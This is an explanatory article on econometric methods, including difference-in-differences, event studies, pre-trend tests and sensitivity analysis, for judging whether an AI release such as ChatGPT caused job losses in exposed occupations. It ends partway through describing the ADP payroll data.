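# Testing whether an AI release caused job losses: pre-trends, anticipation and attribution to a date

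## Comparing jobs before and after an AI release

To test whether an AI release caused job losses, economists usually start by comparing employment before and after the release date. Many use November 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public. They track two groups of occupations: an exposed group, where a language model (the kind of software behind ChatGPT, which reads and writes text) could do or speed up many of the tasks, and a comparison group, where it could do much less. If employment in the exposed group falls relative to the comparison group after the release, the release is a possible cause.

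How good the case is depends on the charge, and people often run three different charges together:

1. Jobs in exposed occupations declined, relative to other jobs, after the release date.
2. Generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images or code on request, caused that decline.
3. One named release, such as ChatGPT, caused it.

The claim that jobs exposed to AI declined is descriptive, and good payroll records can settle it. To say that generative AI caused the decline, a researcher also has to know how those jobs would have fared without it. To attribute the decline to ChatGPT in particular, the researcher has to know how the jobs would have fared if every other AI product had been released but ChatGPT had not. Careful researchers say which of these claims they are making. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study of US payroll records, presents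 its results as descriptive facts rather than causal estimates, but newspaper readers tend to take such results to mean that ChatGPT caused the decline.

### The world without the release

The standard way to make "caused" precise is the potential outcomes framework. Take an occupation *i* in quarter *t*. Write Yᵢₜ(1) for its employment in a world where the release happens and Yᵢₜ(0) for its employment in a world where it does not. The effect of the release on that occupation in that quarter is Yᵢₜ(1) − Yᵢₜ(0). Researchers usually want the average of this difference over the exposed occupations:

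effect on the exposed = E[ Yᵢₜ(1) − Yᵢₜ(0) | exposed ]

where E[ … | exposed ] means the average among exposed occupations. Econometricians call this the average treatment effect on the treated, the "treatment" being whatever event they are studying.

Because the release happened, nobody can observe Yᵢₜ(0) for software developers or copywriters after November 2022, so researchers have to estimate it from other data. They also have to specify what the world labelled (0) contains, which is easy to leave out in ordinary speech. For the claim about generative AI, that world has no generative AI, while for the claim about ChatGPT, it has all the rival products and earlier models but not ChatGPT.

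The two simplest ways to estimate the effect of an AI release on jobs rely on assumptions that are too strong. Comparing exposed and less exposed occupations after the release measures the effect only if both groups would otherwise have had the same employment, as if exposure had been assigned at random. Comparing exposed occupations with their own past works only if nothing else that affects employment changed in the meantime.

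Difference-in-differences combines the two comparisons and needs neither assumption. The researcher takes the change in the exposed group and subtracts the change in the comparison group:

estimate = (exposed after − exposed before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Difference-in-differences goes back to medical research in the 1840s. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) describes it as now the most common design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences. The paper's running example is Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme. Some states widened eligibility in 2014 and others did not, so the paper compares the change in death rates in 978 counties of the expanding states with the change in 1,222 counties where eligibility did not change.

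### Two assumptions

Subtracting the comparison group's change is legitimate only if that change shows what would have happened to the exposed group anyway. This is the parallel trends assumption, which Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2023), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, write in the following form, with the labels changed here to suit occupations:

E[ Y_after(0) − Y_before(0) | exposed ] = E[ Y_after(0) − Y_before(0) | comparison ]

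The comparison assumes that, without the release, average employment would have changed by the same amount in both groups. If so, the exposed group's average employment without the release would have been its average before the release plus the comparison group's change.

The assumption allows the two groups to differ in level by any amount. Exposed occupations can be larger, pay better and have a higher share of graduates, provided those differences would not have made their employment move differently over the period. The assumption fails if there is a confounder, another cause that pushes one group's employment up or down more than the other's.

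The parallel trends assumption is also sensitive to the choice of units. Suppose that without any release, an exposed occupation of 200,000 people and a comparison occupation of 100,000 would each have grown by 10 percent. The trends are parallel in percentage terms, but the first occupation gains 20,000 jobs and the second gains 10,000. A researcher who compared the number of jobs would wrongly attribute the 10,000 difference to the release. Abadie, Angrist and colleagues (2025) stress in *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence* that parallel trends in the logarithm of an outcome, which is roughly the percentage version, rule out parallel trends in the outcome itself. Researchers who make the assumption therefore have to state which units they are using and why.

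The other assumption, which Roth and colleagues call "often hidden", is no anticipation, meaning that the release has no effect before it happens. Formally, Y_before(1) = Y_before(0) for every exposed occupation. If this assumption fails, the "before" measurement already contains some of the effect, and subtracting it removes that part from the estimate. Baker and colleagues point out that if the announcement of a policy already changes behaviour, the treatment begins at the announcement rather than at the official start.

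### The event study

A single before-and-after difference hides the path in between. It cannot distinguish a sudden drop from a slow slide, or a slide that began after the release from one that began a year earlier. An event study estimates the gap between the two groups separately for each period. For occupations observed by quarter, the regression is:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + Σₖ βₖ · (Eᵢ × 1[t = k]) + εᵢₜ

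The symbols have these meanings:

- Yᵢₜ is employment in occupation *i* in quarter *t*, usually in logarithms or as a percentage of its starting level.
- αᵢ is a constant for each occupation, which soaks up all the lasting differences between, say, nurses and accountants.
- λₜ is a constant for each quarter, which soaks up whatever moves all occupations together, such as a recession that hits everyone equally.
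- Eᵢ equals 1 if the occupation belongs to the exposed group and 0 if it belongs to the comparison group.
- 1[t = k] equals 1 when the observation comes from quarter *k* and 0 otherwise.
- βₖ is the coefficient for quarter *k*, the number the researcher is after.
- εᵢₜ is whatever is left over.

The sum Σₖ runs over every quarter except the baseline quarter, which is usually the last one before the event. The regression must omit one quarter because the occupation constants absorb the average gap between the groups, so it can estimate only changes in that gap. Each βₖ is therefore the gap in quarter *k* minus the gap in the baseline quarter. Coefficients for quarters before the event are called leads, and those from the event onward are called lags.

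Abadie and colleagues use data on American divorce to show why the extra detail in an event study is useful. From 1969 onward, many states began to let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. A single difference-in-differences estimate of the reforms' effect is −0.22 divorces per thousand people a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the event study shows effects in both directions. Divorce rose by around 0.3 per thousand for about seven years, then fell to roughly 0.4 below where it would otherwise have been, perhaps because the unhappiest couples had already left by then. The leads stayed close to zero, so the reforming states do not seem to have been diverging from the others beforehand.

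In an invented AI example, the leads (the estimates for the quarters before the release) are less reassuring. The example follows an exposed group of workers and a comparison group over six quarters, with an AI release at the start of the fourth. The gap is the exposed group's employment growth since the first quarter minus the comparison group's, in percentage points. For simplicity, the numbers contain no sampling error.

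| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 (baseline) | 4 (release) | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment gap | 0 | −2 | −4 | −6 | −8 | −10 |
| Event-study coefficient | +4 | +2 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −6 |

Each coefficient is that quarter's gap minus the third quarter's gap of −4. The first quarter's coefficient is 0 − (−4) = +4, and the sixth's is −10 − (−4) = −6. The leads are +4 and +2, and the lags are −2, −4 and −6. The positive leads mean that exposed workers stood higher, relative to the others, in the first two quarters than they did just before the release, so their relative position was already slipping.

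The gap widens by two points every quarter, and this trend does not change at the release. An analyst who skips the event study and uses simple difference-in-differences would still estimate an effect of −6 points, because the mean gap is −2 over the three quarters before the release and −8 over the three quarters after it.

### What a coefficient contains

Each coefficient in the example can be split into its possible sources:

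βₖ = τₖ + (dₖ − d₃) + (aₖ − a₃)

Here τₖ is the true effect of the release in quarter *k*, which is zero before the release. The term dₖ is the gap that would have existed in quarter *k* without the release, so dₖ − d₃ is the differential trend since the baseline quarter. The term aₖ is any early effect, meaning the part of the gap in a quarter before the release that the release caused. From the release onward aₖ is zero, because τₖ then includes everything the release has caused.

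For the last quarter this gives −6 = τ₆ + (d₆ − d₃) − a₃. Parallel trends sets d₆ − d₃ to zero and no anticipation sets a₃ to zero, so under both assumptions τ₆ is −6, the headline estimate. But this is one equation with three unknowns, so the same six numbers are also consistent with other effects. If there was no anticipation, but the gap would have kept widening by two points a quarter without the release, then d₆ − d₃ is −6 and the true effect is zero. If there was no underlying trend, but employers cut jobs early because they saw the technology coming, then a₃ is −4 and the true effect is −10, larger than the estimate.

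*In Defense of the Pre-Test* (Mikhaeil and Harshaw, 2026) sets out the trend part of this split for designs like this one, where the event reaches everyone on the same date. The difference-in-differences quantity equals the true effect under parallel trends, and otherwise differs from it by the size of the violation, measured from a reference period.

The leads are easier to interpret than the lags because τₖ is zero in them, so anything they show must come from a differential trend, an early effect or, in real data, noise. Researchers therefore examine them closely, although Roth and colleagues warn that tests for pre-trends often have low power and can easily miss a real violation. Even a clear lead does not identify its own source. Sun and Shapiro state in their lecture slides, *Linear Panel Event Studies*, that a violation of no anticipation cannot be told apart from a violation of parallel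 trends. The +4 and +2 in the example could come from either or both.

### Deciding who is exposed

The regression takes Eᵢ as given, so researchers must first decide which occupations get a 1. Most use exposure scores, and the most influential set comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), written by a team based largely at OpenAI. The paper uses a version of O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of what people do at work, that listed 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. Human raters and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, labelled tasks by whether a language model could cut the time they take by at least half at equal quality, meaning that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped.

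Each task went into one of three classes. E0 tasks, which offer no such saving, count 0. E1 tasks, where a tool like ChatGPT could deliver the saving by itself, count 1. E2 tasks, where it could do so only with further software built on top, count one half. The occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with tasks that O\*NET marks as core counting double.

For example, an occupation might have three core tasks rated E1, E2 and E0, and two supplemental tasks rated E1 and E0. Core tasks have weight 2 and supplemental tasks weight 1, so the weights add up to 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 8. E1 tasks count fully and E2 tasks count half, so the exposed part is 2 × 1 + 2 × ½ + 1 × 1 = 4 and the score is 4/8 = 0.5. The score would be 0.375 if E2 tasks counted for nothing and 0.625 if they counted fully.

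Researchers commonly rank occupations by score and divide the ranking into fifths, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues do with the GPT-4 ratings. They then compare the upper fifths with the lower ones. This method uses only the order of the scores, so it avoids some of their arbitrariness, but not all of it.

Eloundou and colleagues gave E2 tasks half weight to allow for the extra investment such tasks would need. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) rebuilt the index with seven newer models. They argue that no data can settle how much credit to give for software that does not exist yet. They also adjusted a version of their index to match actual use of the chatbot Claude. That version yields fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores when E2 tasks get half weight, but more when E2 tasks get no weight.

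Exposure scores also depend on which model does the rating. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication by Yin and colleagues in which three newer models applied the 2023 rules and produced average exposure scores that differed by a factor of 3.6. Uniformly higher scores would not change how occupations rank, but the models disagreed most about supervisors and jobs that mix mental and physical work, so some of these occupations would probably land in a different fifth depending on the model. If AI does reduce employment, sorting occupations wrongly will tend to mix the two groups and make the estimated gap between them too small.

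A more basic limit of exposure scores is that they measure only how AI could change the time a task takes. Eloundou and colleagues say their measure does not distinguish between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them, and Mouchel and colleagues add that exposure is neither displacement nor adoption. An occupation can score high even if its employers have never bought an AI licence, or it can grow because cheaper work brings in enough new customers. Researchers therefore have to test whether exposure is linked to falling employment, rather than assume it from the score.

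### A relative effect

ChatGPT became available to workers in every occupation on the same day, to roofers as well as translators. The comparison group therefore has the same technology but less use for it. In studies of Medicaid expansion, by contrast, the comparison group can be states that did not expand the program.

Abadie and colleagues call this kind of study an exposure design. Their main example is a study by the economists Nunn and Qian, who dated the potato's arrival from the Americas to about 1700 for the whole world and asked whether population then grew faster in countries with more land suited to growing it. Every country is treated in such a design, but some have more suitable soil, as some occupations have tasks more suited to AI.

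Grouping occupations into fifths by AI exposure has an advantage over putting the raw exposure score into the regression. In Abadie and colleagues' reworking of the potato data, a single slope implies that ten extra percentage points of suitable land raised population by about 8 percent. Averaging separate estimates for Europe and for the other continents gives about 5.5 percent. The single slope is steeper because the potato raised population more per unit of suitable land in Europe, which also had far more such land. If AI likewise has a larger effect per unit of exposure in the most exposed jobs, one slope for all occupations will overstate the average effect of a given amount of exposure. Separate estimates for each fifth allow the effect to differ.

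Neither version yields the total number of jobs lost. The regression estimates the difference between the release's effect on employment in the exposed group and its effect in the comparison group. The term λₜ, which captures what all occupations share in a quarter, absorbs any effect that is equal in both groups. Suppose that none of the −6 in the last quarter of the example comes from earlier trends or early effects. It could still mean that exposed employment fell by 6 percent and comparison employment stayed the same, that exposed employment fell by 10 percent and comparison employment by 4, or that exposed employment stayed the same and comparison employment grew by 6 percent because AI made the whole economy richer.

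Workers who move between the groups make this worse. The potential outcomes framework, as Roth and colleagues set it out, assumes that one unit's outcome does not depend on what happens to another, which rules out the spillovers that are common in labour markets. Suppose each group has 1,000 workers, and 30 people who would have taken exposed jobs take comparison jobs instead. Exposed employment is 3 percent lower and comparison employment is 3 percent higher, so the gap is −6 percentage points even though all 2,000 people are still at work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report a broadly similar pattern. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations is 19 percent below where it would be had it grown as fast as young workers' employment in less exposed ones, yet they find no evidence of widespread job loss across the economy.

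## Testing whether the decline began before the release

In the invented example, which had no noise, the leads of +4 and +2 showed that exposed workers were falling behind other workers before the release. Real employment records are noisy, so a lead of +2 could reflect either a trend or chance. Researchers usually use a pre-trend test to decide between the two.

### Running the test

The analyst runs the event-study regression to estimate each lead and its standard error, the typical size of the noise in that estimate. Noise in one occupation's employment tends to persist from quarter to quarter, and standard errors that ignore this are usually too small, so economists "cluster" them by occupation to allow for it. The analyst then divides each lead by its standard error. A ratio above 1.96 or below -1.96 counts as significant at the 5 percent level, because a ratio that large would occur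 only 5 percent of the time if the true lead were zero. In the most common version of the test, a study passes if no single lead is significant.

Testing each lead separately raises the chance that noise causes a false alarm. With two independent leads, each tested at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75 percent, and it grows with every further lead. Abadie and colleagues ran simulations that copy the structure of their divorce data, with 14 leads and no true trend. Separate tests with clustered standard errors produced a false alarm 43 percent of the time.

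A joint test avoids this by checking at once whether all the leads are zero. The F and chi-square tests become unreliable when the analyst clusters the errors and tests many leads, so Abadie and colleagues recommend "sup-t" cut-offs instead. To find the cut-off, the analyst simulates pure noise many times and records the largest ratio among the leads each time. The cut-off is the value that this ratio exceeds in only 5 percent of the simulations. For two independent leads, it is about 2.24 instead of 1.96.

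In the divorce simulations, sup-t cut-offs reduced the false alarm rate to 15 percent. This was still three times the intended rate because clustered standard errors are too small when only a few states supply the data for a lead. The wild block bootstrap, a resampling method, reduced the rate to 5 percent but detected only 31 percent of real trends, compared with 50 percent for the ordinary sup-t test.

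### Reading the plot

Most researchers also plot the coefficients in time order, with their confidence intervals, and judge them by eye. If the leads are flat and the lags fall right after the release, a smooth trend cannot easily explain the drop. If the leads and lags lie on one downward line, as in the invented example, a trend explains them just as well as an AI effect does.

Flat leads (pre-treatment estimates near zero) are only weak evidence against a pre-trend if their 95 percent confidence band is wide enough to contain the lags (post-treatment estimates). In Abadie and colleagues' divorce data, many lags fall outside that band, so the data could have revealed a pre-trend as large as the effect.

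Sometimes the software produces the break at the event date. Roth (2024), in *Interpreting Event-Studies from Recent Difference-in-Differences Methods*, simulated 100 units, half of which received a treatment that had no effect. The treated group's outcome rose by 0.5 more than the other group's in every period, before and after treatment. The standard event-study regression correctly produced a straight line. But two popular packages, which implement newer methods for cases where units start treatment on different dates, produced a false break at the event date under their default settings. The R package for Callaway and Sant'Anna's method plotted a kink, and the Stata package for Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess's method plotted a jump.

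The difference comes from the reference period. The standard regression measures every coefficient from the last quarter before the event. The Callaway–Sant'Anna default does this only for the lags, and measures each lead from the quarter just before it. The Borusyak default measures the leads from the earliest quarter and the lags from the average of all quarters before the event. In the invented example, where the gap widens by two points every quarter, these rules give the following coefficients:

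| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (release) | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regression | +4 | +2 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −6 |
| Callaway–Sant'Anna default | none | −2 | −2 | −2 | −4 | −6 |
| Borusyak default | 0 | −2 | −4 | −4 | −6 | −8 |

Many readers would conclude from the Callaway–Sant'Anna row that exposed workers held steady until the release and then began to fall behind. In the Borusyak row, the decline seems to pause at the release. The false step would be larger if the data covered a longer period before the release.

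The Callaway–Sant'Anna method is easy to fix. Setting a "universal" base period in the R package gives the same numbers as the standard regression, provided everyone starts on the same date. The Borusyak method has no equally simple fix, but one of Roth's suggestions is to plot the leads and lags separately. In both methods the lags are still good estimates if parallel trends holds. Callaway has also argued that quarter-by-quarter leads may make anticipation easier to spot. But anyone who sees a bend at November 2022 in an AI study should check the reference periods before interpreting it.

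### What a pass means

Passing the pre-trend test means the analyst found no trend between the first and third quarters. But the estimate of job losses depends on parallel trends from the third quarter to the sixth, which the test cannot check.

Dette and Schumann (2023) point out in *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* that parallel trends in the earlier periods are an extra assumption. Researchers add it because it is hard to see why two groups would start to move in parallel only at the baseline.

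The test is therefore useful only under the assumption that whatever else would have separated the groups after the release was already at work before it. That is reasonable for a slow force such as offshoring, but false for a shock that hits exposed jobs in the same quarter as the release, and the leads will show no sign of it. *On the Informativeness of Specification Tests for Estimator Validity* (2022) argues that neither passing nor failing such a test is generally evidence about whether an estimate is valid, unless the researcher adds assumptions that no data can test.

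### How often a real trend passes

Even a trend that is already under way can pass. Suppose that each lead in the invented example has a standard error of 2 points and that the errors are independent. A lead is then significant if its estimate is more than 1.96 × 2 = 3.92 points from zero. The true first-quarter lead is 4, so its estimate falls within 3.92 points of zero about 48 percent of the time. The true second-quarter lead is 2, and its estimate does so about 83 percent of the time. The chance that both do is

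0.48 × 0.83 ≈ 0.40

The test misses a steady trend of two points a quarter about 40 percent of the time, so its power is about 60 percent. The same trend biases the three lags by −2, −4 and −6 points, or −4 on average. If AI had no effect and the lags were as noisy as the leads, the analyst would find a significant average job loss in about 93 percent of samples. In more than a third of all samples, the leads would pass the test and the analyst would find a significant job loss.

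Tests with cut-offs that properly control false alarms miss this trend more often, about 50 percent of the time for a chi-square test and 53 percent for sup-t. With roughly four times as much data, the standard errors would fall from 2 points to 1, and the one-at-a-time test would miss the trend only 1 percent of the time.

Passing the test is still some evidence against a pre-trend. A study passes about 90 percent of the time if there is no trend and 40 percent of the time if this trend is present. An analyst who gave this trend a 50 percent chance beforehand should lower that to about 31 percent after a pass.

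### Twelve published studies

*Pretest with Caution* (Roth, 2022) checked whether published research has the same weakness. It found 70 papers with an event-study plot in three leading economics journals from 2014 to June 2018. It excluded 43 because the data to reproduce the plot were unavailable, nine because they reported no standard errors, three because they did not measure their estimates from a period before the event, and three because they made no causal claim. None of the remaining 12 papers discussed how large a trend its data could rule out.

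For each of the 12 papers, Roth kept the original number of periods and amount of noise, and added a straight-line trend just steep enough for one-at-a-time tests to detect half the time. Roth then calculated how often a nominal 95 percent confidence interval for the average effect would miss the true effect, which should happen 5 percent of the time. The miss rates ranged from 9 to 76 percent, and in the worst case the bias was larger than the effect the paper had estimated. With trends steep enough for the tests to detect 80 percent of the time, ten of the 12 intervals missed the true effect more than half the time.

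A simple case with one lead, one lag, equal noise and no true effect shows why the results are so bad. A straight trend moves the two estimates equally far from zero in opposite directions, so if the lead is significant only half the time, the lag is also significant half the time, which is ten times as often as it should be. Adding lags makes the problem worse because the bias keeps growing, but adding leads helps because it gives the test more chances to detect the trend.

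These calculations are for straight-line trends. A trend that steepens over time is harder to detect beforehand and biases the estimate more afterwards. The opposite is true of a trend that flattens. A longer history does not always help. In Roth's example, a study of COVID-19 cases, the researcher would learn very little from parallel trends before 2019. The sample may also overrepresent weak tests, since journals may prefer papers that find no significant pre-trend, and noisy data make that finding more likely.

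### Why passing can make the bias worse

Roth found that, for a given trend, the samples that pass the test are usually more biased than the rest, although one would expect the opposite. In 10 of the 12 papers, the bias in the average effect was larger among simulated samples that passed than among all samples. For trends that the tests detect half the time, the bias was up to 48 percent larger for the average effect and up to 103 percent larger for the effect in the first period after the event.

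Every coefficient is measured relative to the third quarter's gap, so any error in that gap shifts all of them. Suppose that by chance the analyst measures the gap as −2 instead of −4. The leads become +2 and 0 instead of +4 and +2, which makes the earlier decline harder to detect. The lags become −4, −6 and −8 instead of −2, −4 and −6, which exaggerates the job loss.

With a single lead, Roth's formula for the average lag estimate among samples that pass is:

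E[lag estimate | pass] = true effect + bias from the trend + c × (E[lead estimate | pass] − true lead)

Here c measures how much of the noise in the lead carries over to the lag. It equals ½ if the noise is equally large in every quarter and independent between quarters. Suppose the analyst tests only the first-quarter lead, whose true value is 4. Among samples that pass, its average estimate is about 2.35, so each lag comes out about 0.8 points too low, on top of the bias from the trend. The average bias grows from −4 to about −4.8. (The same carry-over exists between the two leads, and allowing for it raises the 40 percent pass rate to about 45 percent.)

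Roth proves that passing a pre-trend test always worsens the bias when the noise has this simple form and the trend runs in one direction throughout. Otherwise, passing can increase or reduce the bias. The proof does not cover a temporary dip, such as the fall in earnings that workers often experience just before they enter a training programme. If parallel trends holds, passing an ordinary two-sided test adds no bias.

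### Whether to test at all

Abadie and colleagues accept all this and still recommend testing the leads. Their argument is that some studies have diverging trends and others do not, and the test throws out more of the bad ones. Let θ be the share of studies with diverging trends, π the power of the test and α its false-alarm rate. Let b be the size of the bias that a diverging trend causes, and b* its size among the biased studies that pass. Testing reduces the average bias when

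b* × (1 − π) / [(1 − π)θ + (1 − α)(1 − θ)] < b

If the test detects half of diverging trends and rarely raises false alarms, this simplifies to b*/(2 − θ) < b. If half of all studies have diverging trends (θ = 0.5), testing helps as long as b* is less than about 1.5 times b.

Roth's 12 papers give an idea of how often that holds. For the average effect, the worst ratio is 1.48 and the next worst is 1.30, so testing almost always helps. For the effect in the first period after the event, seven of the 12 ratios are above 1.5, and testing would do more harm than good. Finding no pre-trend is therefore better evidence for an average job loss over several quarters than for a sudden drop in the quarter of the release.

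In simulations by Abadie and colleagues, half the studies had diverging trends, and screening reduced the bias but did not remove it. Roth is less sure that screening helps and recommends that researchers at least work out which trends their test could have detected.

### Requiring evidence that the trend is small

The usual test starts from the assumption that there is no trend, so noisy data make it easier to pass. Egami and Yamauchi (2021) describe the result in *Using Multiple Pre-treatment Periods to Improve Difference-in-Differences and Staggered Adoption Design*: in a small sample, two groups can be on different trends and still pass because the standard errors are large. An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the researcher who wants to call the trend small. The analyst first chooses a threshold U, the largest lead that would be harmless, and then tests

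- null hypothesis: the largest lead is at least U in size;
- alternative: every lead is smaller than U.

A pass requires strong evidence against the null. In the simplest version, every lead estimate must lie between −U and +U, at least 1.645 standard errors from either bound.

In the invented example, the leads are estimated at +4 and +2 with standard errors of 2, so the smallest threshold that passes is 4 + 1.645 × 2 ≈ 7.3 points, which is larger than any of the lags. If both leads were estimated at exactly zero, the study would pass the usual test, but the smallest passing threshold would still be 3.3 points, not far below the average lag of 4.

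Researchers often can't say in advance what size of trend is harmless. Dette and Schumann suggest that they instead report the smallest threshold that passes an equivalence test and compare it with the estimated effect. They applied this to a well-known study of policing in Buenos Aires. After a terrorist attack on a Jewish institution in 1994, 37 of 876 city blocks received extra police protection, and the study estimated that this reduced car thefts there by 0.058 to 0.081 per block per month. The leads had passed the usual test, but the smallest thresholds that passed an equivalence test ranged from 0.086 to 0.156, depending on the version of the test and the number of months. These are all larger than the estimated effect, so a difference in trends could account for the whole effect.

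An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by requiring the analyst to show that pre-trends are small. As Roth and colleagues note in their survey, this means the test is certain to have power against large pre-trends. But many sound studies will fail it for lack of data, and extra leads make it harder to pass because the analyst has to show that they are small too. Even a trend that was small before the release can grow after it.

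Another approach does not require the leads to be close to zero. De Chaisemartin (2026), in *Using Pre-Trends for Inference in Difference-in-Differences*, ranks the change in the gap at the event among all the earlier changes and infers an effect only if it is unusually large. This allows for a steady trend, as long as the changes would have stayed about as large and as variable without the event. In the invented example, the gap moves by −2 at the release, as it did in the earlier quarters, so the ranking gives no sign of an effect.

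The method needs 19 earlier changes, or five years of quarterly data, to cut the chance that the change at the release ranks first by luck to one in twenty. The five years before ChatGPT include the pandemic, when employment gaps probably moved far more than usual.

### A tolerance and a wider interval

None of these tests gives the analyst a trustworthy confidence interval to report after the data pass. Mikhaeil and Harshaw (2026) supply one in *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences*, the latest version of *In Defense of the Pre-Test*. They start with the assumption that makes a pre-trend test worth running: if the violation of parallel trends before the event is no larger than some tolerance M, the violation after the event is no larger than the one before. If the earlier violation exceeds M, they assume nothing about the later one, and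 the analyst should not report an effect estimate.

The test itself is simple. The analyst measures how much the gap changed from each quarter to the next before the event, and summarises the changes by their average size or by the largest one. If the result is below M, the study passes. The analyst then reports

estimate ± (κ × earlier violation + allowance for noise)

where κ is a known number that reflects how a violation builds up over the periods after the event. In the invented example, the largest quarterly change before the release is 2 points. Two points a quarter would add up to 2, 4 and 6 points over the next three quarters, an average of 4, so κ is 2. With a tolerance of 3 points the study passes, and the interval is −4 ± 4, or −8 to 0, before the allowance for noise widens it further. The analyst cannot rule out that AI had no effect. With a tolerance of 1 point, the study fails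 and there is no interval to report.

In large samples, these intervals contain the true effect at least 95 percent of the time among studies that pass, which conventional intervals do not guarantee. This guarantee holds only if the true violation is not too close to M, but Mikhaeil and Harshaw think this restriction will rarely matter in practice because they expect researchers to choose fairly generous tolerances.

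The choice of tolerance looks like the bigger difficulty, since Mikhaeil and Harshaw offer no general rule for it. They re-analysed data on Virginia, which passed a right-to-carry gun law in 1989, using Maryland as the comparison. For assault rates, the study passed when they averaged the year-to-year changes and set the tolerance at a fifth of the average rate. It failed when they used the largest deviation from the baseline year and a tolerance of half the average rate. A researcher who chose between these rules after seeing the data could decide whether the study passed.

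## How much an earlier trend could explain: young workers' payroll records

If a decline had visibly begun before an AI release, estimating how much of the later fall the earlier trend could explain is more useful than a pre-trend test that only gives a pass or a fail. Rambachan and Roth (2023) provide a method in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*. The researcher assumes that the differential trend after the event was not too different from the one before it, works out which effects are consistent with that assumption, and then loosens the assumption until zero is one of those effects. The economists Manski and Pepper had used a version of this idea in a 2018 study of gun laws. Rambachan and Roth added other kinds of limits on the trend, as well as confidence intervals that allow for noise.

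The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues is a good candidate for estimating how much an earlier trend could explain, because employment of young workers in exposed occupations had been falling relative to that of their less exposed peers for more than two years when ChatGPT came out.

### Two limits on the trend

Rambachan and Roth assume no anticipation, so each event-study coefficient contains only the true effect, τₖ, and the differential trend since the baseline quarter, δₖ:

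before the event: βₖ = δₖ

after the event: βₖ = τₖ + δₖ

The researcher still has to decide how far the trend could have moved the gap after the event.

One way to do this is the relative magnitudes restriction:

|δₜ₊₁ − δₜ| ≤ M̄ × maxₛ |δₛ₊₁ − δₛ|

Here *t* is the baseline quarter or any later one, and *s* is any quarter before the baseline. After the event, the trend can change the gap from one quarter to the next by at most M̄ times the largest quarterly change before the event. Setting M̄ to 0 assumes parallel trends, while setting it to 1 assumes that the trend's quarterly changes after the event were no larger than the largest one before it.

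In the invented example from the earlier sections, the gap moved by 2 points a quarter before the release, and the coefficient three quarters after the baseline was −6. The restriction allows these effects in that last quarter:

| M̄ | Trend allowed by the last quarter | Effect in the last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 |
| 0.5 | −3 to +3 | −9 to −3 |
| 1 | −6 to +6 | −12 to 0 |
| 2 | −12 to +12 | −18 to +6 |

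The breakdown value is the smallest M̄ at which the range includes zero. In this example, it is 1. With real data, the researcher uses the smallest M̄ at which a confidence interval includes zero.

The smoothness restriction limits how sharply the trend can bend:

|(δₜ₊₁ − δₜ) − (δₜ − δₜ₋₁)| ≤ M, for every quarter *t*

M̄ is a ratio, but M is in the units of the outcome. If M is 0, the trend must continue in a straight line. In the invented example, that line reaches −6 in the last quarter, which leaves an effect of zero. If the slope can change by half a point each quarter, the effect lies between −3 and +3. No value of M lets the analyst conclude that jobs were lost, whereas relative magnitudes with M̄ at 0.5 implies a loss of at least 3 points from the same six numbers. The results differ because under relative magnitudes the old trend is a guide to the size of later shocks, in either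 direction, while under smoothness the gap was already following that trend.

Researchers can narrow the range if they know the direction of a shock. If some other event could only have hurt exposed workers, δ cannot be positive after the release, and the range at M̄ = 1 shrinks from [−12, 0] to [−6, 0].

Both ranges widen over time, in proportion to the number of quarters under relative magnitudes and roughly with the square of that number under smoothness. They also widen when the leads are noisy, as Roth and colleagues point out, so noisy data do not help a study the way they help it pass a pre-trend test.

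### Choosing between them

Rambachan and Roth recommend the relative magnitudes restriction when researchers are worried about shocks similar in size to earlier ones, and the smoothness restriction when they are worried about slow changes, such as long-run shifts in labour supply.

In July 2009 France cut the value-added tax on sit-down restaurant meals from 19.6 to 5.5 percent. Benzarti and Carloni found that restaurants' profits then rose relative to those of other service firms. The gap had also moved between 2006 and 2007, so their leads fail the usual pre-trend test. Industry shocks rarely follow a smooth path, so Rambachan and Roth used relative magnitudes. With M̄ at 1, the tax cut still raised profits in 2009 by roughly 7 to 36 percent, and the breakdown value was about 2. How reassuring that is depends on what else happened in 2009, a year of deep recession. For the average effect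 over four years, the interval includes zero at M̄ = 1, because the two groups had more time to drift apart.

*Sensitivity Analysis for Parallel Trends in Difference-in-Differences Using honestdid in Stata* works through an example on American health insurance, comparing 22 states that expanded Medicaid in 2014 with 16 that never did. The leads pass the usual pre-trend test, with a p-value of 0.518, and the breakdown value is between 1.5 and 2, which makes the result about as robust as the payroll study's. The payroll study failed the pre-trend test, but it can withstand violations at least as large relative to those in its own past.

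The smoothness example is closer to the AI case. Lovenheim and Willen estimated how US state laws requiring school districts to bargain with teachers' unions affected students' employment as adults. The conventional estimate for women is negative and statistically significant. But women's employment was already falling before the laws passed, and 15 years afterward it was higher than it would have been if the decline had continued in a straight line. When Rambachan and Roth allow for a straight or nearly straight trend, the confidence interval contains only positive effects, but it includes zero when they allow slightly more curvature.

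### What the payroll records contain

ADP processes payrolls for American firms that together employ more than 26 million people. In their August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues limit their main sample to firms with records in every month from January 2021 to June 2026. This sample covers between 3.5 million and 5 million full-time employees a month. To examine pre-trends, they use a smaller set of firms with records going back to January 2018.

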